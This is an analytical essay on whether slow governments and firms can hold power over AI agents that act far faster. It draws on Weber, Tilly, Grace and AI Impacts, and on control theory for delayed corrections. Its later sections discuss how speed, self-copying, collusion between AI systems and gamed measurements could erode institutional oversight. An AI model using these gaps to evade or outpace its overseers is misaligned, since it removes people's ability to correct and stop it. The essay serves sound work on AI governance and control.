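# Whether slow, unwise institutions can hold power over much faster AI systems

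## The argument from slow rulers

Governments and large firms hold power even though they decide slowly and the people in charge are often no cleverer than the people who must obey them. A legislature can spend years on one law. Some people see this as a reason to hope that slow institutions, meaning lasting organisations that decide through roles and procedures, might also be able to rule fast AI agents. These agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages. They may come to work hundreds or thousands of times faster than the people responsible for them. Others think this speed is how people will lose control.

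In steps, the hopeful argument runs:

1. Governments and firms hold most power.
2. They decide more slowly, and often less wisely, than many of the people they rule.
3. So neither speed nor wisdom is necessary for power.
4. AI systems would stand to institutions as those people do.
5. So institutions could hold power over AI systems much faster than themselves.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They observe that societies and firms do not pick their leaders for intellectual capacity, and they expect AI systems with superior information processing to be more useful as engineers and scientists than as rulers, because such processing helps less the further ahead one plans. A complex weather model is much more accurate than a rule of thumb over a few days but hardly more accurate over a long period, and they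 think the same holds for running a company or a country. They also argue that an AI system with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people, who would have powerful AI tools of their own.

That essay is about the quality of thinking more than its speed, and part of its evidence is out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had worked mainly in games. By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* could cite a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that Claude Mythos Preview can do tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. That is still far shorter than the years over which a company's strategy succeeds or fails, so the claim about very long plans remains open, but the range of work that counts as "short-term" has grown considerably.

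### What the steps prove

A single slow ruler with power is enough to show that speed is not necessary for power. There have been thousands, so step 3 holds. But it is a weak claim, because it leaves open how often slow rulers keep their power and how large a gap in speed they can survive. Similarly, the fact that some people survive a fall from a third-floor window doesn't show that people can survive a fall from the thirtieth floor.

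Step 3 is also compatible with speed being useful. Slow rulers must have some other advantage that makes up for their slowness, and a big enough gap in speed might outweigh that advantage.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 4, the claim that AI systems would be in the same position as quick people are now. But a government office is slow because of its procedures, while the clerk who handles a file thinks about as fast as the citizen who sent it. When the state has to match one person's pace, it sends another person, such as a police officer to chase a thief. No official can read as fast as a large group of AI agents can write. Every historical case behind step 3 has human minds on both sides, so step 4 extends the pattern well beyond those cases. It also assumes that whatever gives institutions their power over people, whether wages, prisons or habit, would have a counterpart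 that works on software.

### Slow is one thing, unwise another

Step 2 contains two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The Korea Times opinion article *Execution is the new scarcity in the age of AI* (2026) describes organisations in which an AI system produces a recommendation in seconds, but people take weeks to agree on it. The analysis may be right, but the plan would burden the operations, legal and finance departments in different ways, and somebody has to accept the blame if it fails.

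It is harder to show that rulers are unwise. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly all men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at age 18. Members of parliament scored about 0.84 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and mayors 0.68. Doctors, lawyers and academic economists scored higher still. On a separate rating of leadership, though, politicians and chief executives did better than the academics. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) similarly found that Swedish chief executives differ from other skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability.

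Leaders, at least in Sweden, are capable people but not the country's best thinkers. This supports a modest version of step 2, but not the popular view that leaders are fools. A test taken at 18 is also a poor measure of how well a ministry decides. An institution's judgement also depends on its information, incentives and procedures, and a slow chief executive can employ quicker people.

Slowness and poor judgement are separate faults, and either can occur without the other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions the poll before a rocket launch, in which controllers ask every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. The poll is slow but shows good judgement, because a delay usually costs far less than a failed launch. The market for British government bonds in 2022, discussed in Fair Observer's *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026), shows speed with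 poor judgement. Pension funds relied on liability-driven investment, a way of matching what they own to the pensions they owe. When yields moved suddenly, the models behind this strategy reacted faster than the mechanisms for steadying the market could work, and liquidity fell in a spiral. Models that watch similar signals tend to act in unison, so a sale that is sensible for one fund can be ruinous when all of them make it.

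Extra time would help a government that is merely slow, but it would do little for one that judges badly.

### Power, latency, throughput and speed ratio

Power is the ability to get one's way on what matters, even against resistance. So a tax authority that misses many small evasions still has power if it collects the taxes that pay for the state. An institution could likewise lose any number of small exchanges with AI agents and keep its power, as long as it wins the large ones.

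Latency is the time from an event to the decision that responds to it. Throughput is the amount of work or information that someone handles per unit of time. A tax office with high latency can still have high throughput if it takes months over a return but settles millions in a year. Hiring more inspectors raises its throughput, but does not shorten the latency if every hard case must still wait for the same committee.

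An agent's overseer is the person or institution responsible for directing, checking and stopping it. The speed ratio is the time the overseer takes to respond divided by the time the agent takes for one action. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its overseer takes an hour to respond, the speed ratio is 360, and the agent will have taken about 360 actions before the response to the first one arrives.

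Whether that is dangerous depends on how much time is left before the outcome is fixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues include this in their definition of control, which requires that people can detect a problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while doing so can still change the result. An hour is soon enough if the 360 actions are edits to a draft, but even a minute is too long if the third action is an irreversible bank transfer.

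### Three kinds of speed

People who call AI "fast" may mean that one system works quickly, that many copies of it run at once, or that technology and society change quickly. Each of these calls for a different response.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 5,000 tokens a day, or roughly 2 million a year. A hypothetical model writing 50 tokens a second would produce the worker's daily amount in 100 seconds. In 24 hours it would produce about 4.3 million tokens, more than two years of the worker's reading and listening. But the same model is only about forty times faster than someone typing sixty words a minute. Much of the difference between the two comparisons arises because people stop to sleep, attend meetings and do other things, so a ratio in the hundreds does not require a machine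 that thinks hundreds of times faster from moment to moment.

Running copies of an AI system in parallel gets more work done in the same time, even though no single copy is faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The comparison is Anthropic's own, and the effort was unequal, since 800 hours is perhaps ten times what two people work in a week. But nine agents working in parallel can complete those 800 hours in under four days.

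Copies of an AI system are hard to oversee even for someone who responds instantly, because an overseer can attend to only one copy at a time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and in too great a volume for the legally responsible person to supervise, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many agents. Nine agents with a speed ratio of 360 take 3,240 actions before the overseer's first answer arrives.

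The pace of change is a separate issue, because it concerns how quickly legislatures and regulators can respond to the technology as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts capabilities that improve from month to month with major laws that typically take years. It gives the example of some rules that use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needs close attention. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which the training threshold does not capture. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that acts through physical machines, uses "governance lag" to mean the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change and an institutional response able to deal with it. Part of that lag comes before any deliberation,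 since a government cannot respond to deployments that nobody reports.

A process that uses a very fast system can still be slow overall. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If nine-tenths of a job becomes a thousand times faster, the whole job becomes only about ten times faster, because the last tenth takes as long as before. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. As long as people keep such a step, it holds the work to something like a human pace, which also gives a company an obvious reason to drop it.

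### Losing control through speed

In 2024 Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out the opposing case in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, from the research group AI Impacts. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers human extinction and a drastic loss of human influence over the long-run future. The argument starts with a car's stopping distance. The car keeps moving while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a crash if the obstacle is too close.

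The argument's first premise is that advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. One objection is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies do, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that very rapid change is not certain at all. The evidence now favours the premise for AI itself. Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the research results in one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. The evidence is thinner for society. The Korea Times describes many organisations that use AI heavily but gain little strategic value from it.

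The second premise is that faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Control here includes noticing problems, responding before they grow, preparing for them and understanding a situation before choosing. AI Impacts notes, however, that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, and the shorter version adds that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. This is the most serious objection, since it makes control depend on whether AI-assisted detection and response can keep up with AI-assisted change, rather than on a fixed human limit. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem does not by itself prevent it.

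On this argument, events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* compares this to Tetris, in which the pieces fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the game is lost. Regulators have begun to take a version of this worry seriously. *Agents of Change, Indeed* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". But people can still make the decisions that matter without being involved in each action. In the same speech, Breeden suggested that regulators look at market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, which would leave people out of individual trades but keep a human decision about the market as a whole.

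The last premise is that the future will probably be bad by human standards unless people are continually involved in choosing it. The paper's objection is that deliberate steering may never have contributed much to civilisation's survival, so losing it would do less harm than one might think. But past drift took place in a world that humans ran, so even unplanned outcomes had to suit a fair number of them.

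Two more of the listed objections apply to the whole argument. One is that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so the burden of proof should be high. The other is that the same reasoning would raise alarm about a wide range of technologies, many of them perhaps harmless. Both objections are stronger against a prediction of extinction than against a prediction that institutions will lose power, which could happen without anyone dying.

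AI Impacts also separates four versions of the argument. In one, AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace. The others concern how fast developers produce new AI systems, how fast AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how fast technology changes society. These three are about the pace of change, so a ruler's ability to stop any agent within a second would not answer them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues that the less time passes between the first serious warning and the arrival of highly capable agents, the less anyone can learn from the warning. None of the four versions covers the number of copies. Grace (2026) comes closer to it in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, where she describes AI as the industrialisation of mental work, which was slow to scale up while it had to come from human brains.

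### What would decide between them

The two arguments do not contradict each other. One holds that institutions could keep power over fast AI, and the other that events could become too fast for people to matter. Both may be true, of different systems or at different times. AI Impacts itself records, as an objection to a neighbouring argument, that people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are. To choose between the arguments for any given case, one has to know how an institution's power over AI would actually work, and that comes down to five questions:

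- How much can go wrong, beyond repair, between one correction by the overseer and the next?
- Can an agent get what it is after without passing a step that someone outside its control must permit, and does anyone look properly before permitting it?
- Who could do without the other for longer, the institution without the agents' work or the agents without the electricity, chips and money that institutions supply?
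- When an institution sets fast AI systems to manage other fast AI systems, does it still determine the result, or does it only keep the right to sign?
- Can AI agents act together more easily than the governments and firms that would have to restrain them?

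## Why slow institutions have power over people

Institutions have power over people for several reasons, hardly any of which depend on speed. Some are physical, such as having more armed people than anyone else, and others come from money, paperwork or habit. A few of these advantages would work on AI systems with little change, but several depend on facts about human beings so familiar that people rarely state them.

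### Force and taxes

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its aims. The state is the one body in a territory that can successfully claim the right to use physical force, and everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber did not think that force is the state's normal tool. Most people pay their taxes without ever meeting an officer. But the state can send one, and a person who wants to turn him away has no lawful way to bring a larger force.

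In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) describes how European rulers got this monopoly, and compares them to racketeers who charge for protection from dangers they partly create. Early kings shared the use of force with lords, pirates and bandits. The Tudor monarchs of England broke up the great lords' private armies, pulled down their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by violence and made it harder for them to get help from their tenants. In France, Cardinal Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the later 1620s, but the crown took another half-century to achieve it. Tilly admits that his essay has few illustrations and no proper evidence, so it offers a theory of how states grew without demonstrating it.

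Kings did not have to react faster than their lords, because a lord could not move his castle, and recruiting, arming and feeding an army took months and was hard to hide. A king who needed half a year to respond could still be in time.

Rulers used taxes to pay for armed force, which helped them collect the taxes. Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince needs 50 million pounds' worth of armed force to hold off his enemies and control his subjects. If he can collect 75 million in taxes for that purpose, he has 25 million left, some of which he could spend on more force. Lane also thought that violence is cheaper to produce on a large scale. If so, the strongest ruler in an area will tend to get stronger.

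No army could govern a whole country by itself. European kings could not afford enough staff to reach every subject, so until the French Revolution they relied on local magnates, who might turn against them. Later governments sent their own officials into towns and villages and set up police forces that answered to the state.

### Files, staff and legitimacy

In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1921) described the modern office as having fixed duties, a hierarchy, written files and general rules that newcomers can learn. The office continues when its holder leaves. Weber regarded this kind of office as a historical exception. The rulers of many earlier empires did their most important business through personal companions, whose powers were vague and lasted only for a single case.

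A modern bureaucracy can wait longer than a person can. A tax authority can pursue a debt for fifteen years, through several changes of staff, because each new official can learn from the file what the debtor owes and from the rules what to do about it. The debtor has only one working life in which to resist. Rules and files also make it easy for an institution to grow, since ten clerks with the same rulebook can handle roughly ten times as many ordinary cases as one.

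Rulers need staff to carry out their orders. Weber thought that rulers keep their staff loyal through pay and social honour, and that the staff ultimately stay loyal because they fear losing these. The staff of a modern state also don't own their equipment, so an army officer who breaks with the government loses his soldiers and tanks as well as his salary.

Finally, institutions have power through legitimacy, which roughly means that people accept a ruler's right to rule. Weber gave three reasons they accept it: tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the validity of legal rules. Tilly prefers the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's more cynical definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will back up a given authority's decisions. When a court fines a company, the company's agreement matters less than the bank's willingness to freeze its account.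 Subjects who do not accept a decision also usually find it hard to act together.

The two definitions have different consequences for AI. An AI agent may have no beliefs about tradition or law for an institution to rely on. Under Stinchcombe's definition, this would not matter much as long as banks, courts and electricity companies kept confirming each other's decisions about the agent.

### A slow project with a very large output

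The American government, for example, had long latency but very high throughput when it built the first atomic bomb. In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. A physicist could have read that letter and made up his mind in an afternoon. The government set up committees, and the army did not create the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, until August 1942. The project tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

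Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, estimates that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Each year of the project therefore contained as much work as 2,500 forty-year careers. Grace notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for thinking fast, joined the project without making it a quick job. She thinks some individuals may have saved a lot of labour, but that they were more probably managers than scientists. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, likewise gives more credit to the design of the institution, with its laboratories, procurement offices and military commands, than to individual genius.

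So the government was much slower than von Neumann and much more powerful. But the three-year delay between the letter and the army's project did no fatal harm only because nobody else built a bomb in the meantime. The other governments that might have built one were slow too.

Small-group experiments give some support to the idea that groups outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone did. On the hardest problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. But larger groups are not always better. In a 1952 study that used puzzles like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. Extra people help most when they can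 divide the work. For example, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one.

### The corporation argument

Grace used the record of corporations to criticise the usual case for existential risk from AI. In her outline, that case has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Their goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a system exactly the right ones.
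3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and making as much money as possible is different from making people's lives go well. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal either. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. Grace says the argument "proves too much about corporations", because the same reasoning implies that they should wipe people out or take over. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

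She anticipates the obvious answers, that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She responds that the case for AI risk should then mention whichever difference matters. That seems a fair demand, and it can be met. Being made of people also limits how fast a corporation can think and grow.

Critics replied along these lines in the same year, arguing that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity as a whole. It employs a small part of the population, its employees only partly share its aims, and getting them to work together is expensive. AI developers, however, have reasons to keep building more capable systems, because some things people want are very difficult and because rivals keep raising the standard. For example, a party that wants to win an election against an opponent with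 a powerful AI system needs a better one. Grace defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but the critics are more worried about the more powerful systems that come after it.

The ability needed for a takeover is not fixed, though. People may get better at controlling AI systems as they gain experience, and they may use some systems to keep others in check. A modern soldier could defeat far more opponents than a soldier with a sword could, but he still can't conquer a country, partly because its defenders have modern weapons too. Whether using some AI systems to check others would work depends a great deal on whether the systems would side with one another.

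### Governments are the harder comparison

Another objection is that Grace chose the wrong institutions. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do. Governments also have a worse record than corporations. They have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results.

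Corporations might have behaved the same way if they had been the strongest organisations. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, but if governments allowed it, some company might well keep them. The good behaviour of corporations is therefore partly due to the power governments have over them.

This weakens Grace's argument, but it also gives the hopeful argument from slow rulers a better example than a king and his subjects. Here one slow institution controls others that are more capable than any individual and have goals of their own. However, a ministry and a company work at about the same speed, since both hold meetings, employ lawyers and wait for signatures. And no institution controls the great powers. No government or other organisation has ever ruled everyone, and governments have eventually fallen, but neither is guaranteed to remain true after large changes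 in technology. Overall, the record of governments does not clearly support either side.

### Success does not come from individual intelligence

Grace also disputes the common idea that humans have power over other animals because each human is clever. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from banks and communications that let strangers work together. Within one society, greater intelligence seems to bring fairly modest rewards. Grace cites a very rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ.

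It follows that nobody should expect an AI system slightly smarter than one person to outdo a project of a hundred thousand people. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's accumulated information and at coordinating. She doubts that they would get the other things that make a person powerful in a society, such as pay, property, legal rights and a position in which others listen. For example, an AI system does not grow richer by working if the money goes to its owner.

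A lot then depends on how many AI systems there are. Grace herself says that AI systems which together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Alice is weak because she is alone. A company that runs a hundred thousand copies of an AI system has a workforce much closer to that of the Manhattan Project, and the copies can share discoveries far more easily than people can.

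### Institutions as an older kind of AI

Some writers go further than Grace and describe institutions as a form of artificial intelligence. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, they pursue goals, and they can replace nearly any employee, including the chief executive. Whatever a corporation sells, it must make money to survive, so Stross compares it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

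Stross does not find the comparison reassuring, because he thinks people already have trouble controlling the slow kind. Regulators often come from the industries they regulate, since hardly anyone else understands the technology, and they may end up serving their former colleagues. Laws also arrive late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, which tell visitors that a website is tracking them, took effect in 2011, when websites could already track people without cookies. Uber had spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled, eight years after the company's founding, that it was a taxi service. Stross expects the law to do even worse against AI systems that change too fast for it.

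The web case suggests roughly how small a gap can cause trouble. Stross quotes a 1995 remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, that the web went through five years' worth of change every year. That is only a rule of thumb, and it describes the pace of change rather than the speed of any one agent. But the gap it describes is a factor of five, and the hopeful argument has to hold for factors of hundreds or thousands.

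An internet joke compares language models to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a 1931 horror novel. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* restates their view and calls it a "category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. On this view, a model is more like a library or a market, because it gathers and reorganises what many people have thought.

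If that is right, the sensible question is how the new systems will fit in with the older ones, rather than who will rule whom. This view may well be right about a model that only answers questions, but an AI agent can cause trouble for its overseer without motives of its own, because someone can give it a task. DeLong shares much of this outlook and calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, but he adds that the new systems are fast and may become autonomous.

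A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article gives a good reason not to take the comparison literally. Corporations are not superintelligences, the reader argues, because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had recognised the problem for some time. By contrast, even a grandmaster can seldom correct a strong chess program. If the objection is right, success in governing corporations is little evidence that institutions could govern systems whose mistakes no outsider can spot.

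### Other people as an obstacle

Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) offers a more down-to-earth reason for hope. Elkus thinks intellectuals overrate intelligence because they underestimate how hard it is to get other people to do things. He calls the many obstacles to carrying out a plan "friction", a term he borrows from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz.

Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and depended on spies and officials for information about how Ukrainians would respond. Nobody could contradict him, so people at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. An AI system that needed people to carry out its plans would face the same kinds of lies and misunderstandings. People also deceive machines on purpose, as when Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies'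 software into raising fares.

He grants that none of this decisively refutes the stories in which AI destroys humanity. But it does make a plan that relies on manipulating thousands of people look much less certain to work. Friction hinders institutions too. Putin had an army and a state, and they misled him. An AI agent could also trick an institution's measurements, as the drivers did. And friction between people protects less when an agent can get what it wants through software alone.

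### What a fast subject would change

The sources of power described above have always worked on human subjects, and three facts about such subjects matter here.

Slow institutions have power over people partly because no person is a thousand times faster than the officials who police them. A government that faces more fraudsters can hire more investigators, but those investigators could not keep up with an AI agent that rewrites its false claims every few seconds unless they used AI systems too.

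People also can't copy themselves. A population that grows by one per cent a year takes about seventy years to double, which gives even a slow government time to train more police and open more tax offices. The number of AI agents can double as soon as someone provides the computers. Locking up a person stops that person, but shutting down one copy of a program doesn't stop the others. AI Impacts notes that humans have no division between software and hardware, so physical barriers such as fences contain them more reliably than they contain digital systems.

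The third fact, probably the most important for slow rulers, is that people can be punished late. Someone thinking of cheating on his taxes in March knows that he will still be the same person in November, with a home and a reputation to lose, so an institution can influence what he does in March even if it responds months later. Grace points out that society relies heavily on such incentives, and that even very bad people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She thinks incentives would probably keep a smaller range of goals in check in more capable creatures. An AI agent may finish its task and stop running within an hour, and it may have nothing it minds losing, in which case a fine that arrives months later would make no difference to it.

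Late punishment could still make a difference to an AI agent's owner. Governments can fine, tax and imprison the people who build AI systems, run them or house their computers, and those people are no faster than anyone else. This is currently the most straightforward way for a slow institution to have power over a fast AI system. It works only if someone can find the owner, the owner can control the agent, and the harm is small enough for late punishment to be useful.

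The table applies these points to each source of power. Its verdicts are judgements about how each source works, because no government has yet had to rule AI systems that resisted it for long.

| Source of power | Why it works on people | Over AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Organised force | People and buildings are in one place, and officers can reach them | Weakens: officers can seize computers and arrest owners, but copies may be running elsewhere |
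| Taxation | People need property and income, which the state can find | Holds while people own the systems and receive what they earn |
| Late punishment | People remain themselves and fear losing what they have | Weakens: it may not affect the agent, but it still affects the owner |
| Permanence | An office outlives the people who resist it | Weakens: developers can store a model unchanged for as long as they like |
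| Records | Officials know what happened and what the rules require | Could pass to AI systems, if officials can no longer read the files without them |
| Many people working in parallel | No individual can do as much work as a large staff | Could pass to AI systems, which can run in many copies |
| Loyal staff | Officials want their pay and standing | Weakens as AI systems replace officials, because pay and honour may not move them |
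| Legitimacy | Courts, banks and other authorities confirm each other's decisions | Holds while people make those decisions, but could pass if they routinely approve what AI systems propose |

A slow institution relies more than a fast one on permanence and records to finish what it started. Losing its advantage in parallel work would hurt it even more than losing these. Parallel work was the Manhattan Project's main advantage over any single brilliant physicist. If a government's opponents could match its capacity for parallel work, the government would still be slow, and its enormous workforce would no longer make up for that.

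## When slow feedback can steer a fast system

A slow overseer can steer a very fast system if the system's mistakes fade by themselves. If the mistakes grow, simple corrections stop working beyond a certain delay, which is simple to calculate in the easiest cases. Engineers can use control theory, the study of how to keep machines on course, to work out fairly exactly how much can go wrong between corrections, and the result depends less on how much faster the system is than its overseer than one might expect.

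### Measure, compare, correct

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a system, compares it with the desired state (the set point), and makes a correction that depends on the difference. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the 20 degrees the householder has chosen, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold.

A thermostat works the same way whether frost or an open window has made the room cold. Feedback may therefore help institutions that are not very wise, since it can work without a full understanding of what caused a problem. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists making good systems from bad components among the strengths of feedback. It also warns that feedback carries measurement errors into the system and may cause instability.

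Delay is a common reason for the instability. Someone in a shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change because cold water is still in the pipe, and turns it further. Then the water scalds him and he turns the tap back too far. At any fixed setting the water would have settled at a steady temperature, so the swings come entirely from strong corrections based on an out-of-date measurement.

The delay in a feedback loop is the time from an event until the correction takes effect. It consists of the institution's latency and the time its decision takes to reach the system and change it, which can also be long.

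### When mistakes fade

A house with a thermostat has two control loops. The thermostat acts every few minutes, while the householder changes the set point perhaps twice a year. Engineers call this a separation of timescales. It works when the fast loop settles long before the slow controller acts again, because the slow controller can then ignore everything except where the fast loop settles.

A central bank steers in a similar way. Its committee sets an interest rate every few weeks, while traders change prices many times a second. The committee doesn't inspect the trades. It relies on most disturbances dying away before the next meeting, and it gets into trouble when they don't, as in the British bond market in 2022.

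The human body uses the same arrangement. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) describes a simple test. If you shake your hand in front of your eyes while keeping your head still, the hand looks blurred, but it looks much sharper if you keep it still and shake your head equally fast. The eye muscles are the same in both cases, but the brain has to follow a moving hand by sight, which is slow, whereas a quick reflex steadies the eyes when the head moves.

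Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, argue that layered control explains how people move quickly and accurately even though their nerves must trade speed against accuracy. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) adapts this work to a simplified model of movement, in which slow, accurate vision plans ahead and fast, inaccurate reflexes deal with bumps. No other design does better in that model, and the model's predictions matched people's behaviour in a biking simulator surprisingly well.

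According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, autopilots and electronic flight controls turned pilots from direct operators of aircraft into "parameter adjusters", who set boundaries and leave the details to the machine.

If a system returns to its set point by itself, there is no limit on the delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) calls this case trivial, since a controller that does nothing keeps the system stable. A slow controller that does intervene should keep its correction weaker than the system's own tendency to return, so that no delay can turn the correction into growing swings.

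AI agents can correct some of their mistakes without waiting for a person. If an agent runs tests after every change to a program and undoes the changes that fail, many of its errors disappear within minutes, and a manager who checks in once a day can still decide where the project goes. But the same agent may copy a faulty file to other machines, or base a week's work on a wrong assumption that no test covers, and those errors grow until someone finds them.

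### When mistakes grow

The simplest model of a growing mistake with a late correction is

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x(t) is the size of the error at time t, and dx/dt is how quickly it changes. The growth rate a is above 0, so an uncorrected error grows exponentially and doubles every 0.693/a units of time. The overseer's correction is proportional to the error as it was τ units of time earlier, with a strength k that engineers call the gain.

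Without the delay this would be easy, because any k larger than a makes the error shrink. With the delay, some k works only if a·τ is below 1. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove this and give the longest delay that each gain can tolerate:

longest delay = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Suppose errors double every hour. Then a is 0.693 per hour, and 1/a is 1.44 hours, or about 87 minutes. An overseer who takes longer than that to respond cannot stabilise the system by this method, however strong his corrections are. The formula also gives the limits for particular gains.

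| Strength of the correction | Longest delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 81 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 65 minutes |
| 2 times | 52 minutes |
| 5 times | 24 minutes |
| 10 times | 13 minutes |

A stronger correction has to come sooner. If the delay is an hour, a correction of 1.5 times the growth rate shrinks the error, but a correction of twice the growth rate causes widening swings. The overseer keeps pushing for an hour after the error has gone and creates an error in the opposite direction, which then grows too. As the delay gets longer, the strongest usable correction gets weaker, and at 87 minutes it is no stronger than the growth. An institution that reacts harshly to make up for being late can therefore do worse than if it had reacted mildly.

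Engineers prefer to stay well inside such limits. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems*, on systems with a single input and a single output, give two rules of thumb. The loop has to respond at a frequency above about twice the growth rate a, and a delay limits that frequency to about one divided by the delay. Both rules can hold only if the delay is less than 1/(2a), or about 43 minutes in this example.

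An overseer who takes a day to answer is far outside all of these limits. Errors that double every hour double 24 times in a day, so one wrong record at noon on Monday would become about 17 million by noon on Tuesday. If the database had only a million records, the growth would stop earlier, but only because every record would already be wrong.

Stability therefore depends on a·τ, which measures how much errors grow during one response. The earlier agent had a speed ratio of 360, and its overseer needs an hour to respond. If the agent's errors double once a day, that delay hardly matters. If they double every ten minutes, the speed ratio is still 360, but the errors are 64 times larger by the time the overseer responds, and no gain can stabilize the system.

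Speed still matters when errors grow with each action rather than with each hour. If the agent in the main example does the same work a hundred times faster, its errors also double a hundred times faster, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 87 minutes to 52 seconds. So the hopeful argument from slow rulers can hold at a speed ratio in the thousands if mistakes fade, but if they grow with each action, the overseer's delay must shrink by the same factor as the agent's speed increases.

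### What prediction can add

The 87-minute limit applies to an overseer who only reacts to old measurements. An overseer can do better by predicting where the system will be when the next correction arrives. In the method Kunisch and Rodrigues describe, the controller estimates the present state, calculates how much it will grow during the delay, includes the effects of corrections already on their way, and responds to the result. This can stabilise the system however long the delay is, provided that the model, the measurements and the assumed delay are exactly right and nothing unexpected happens.

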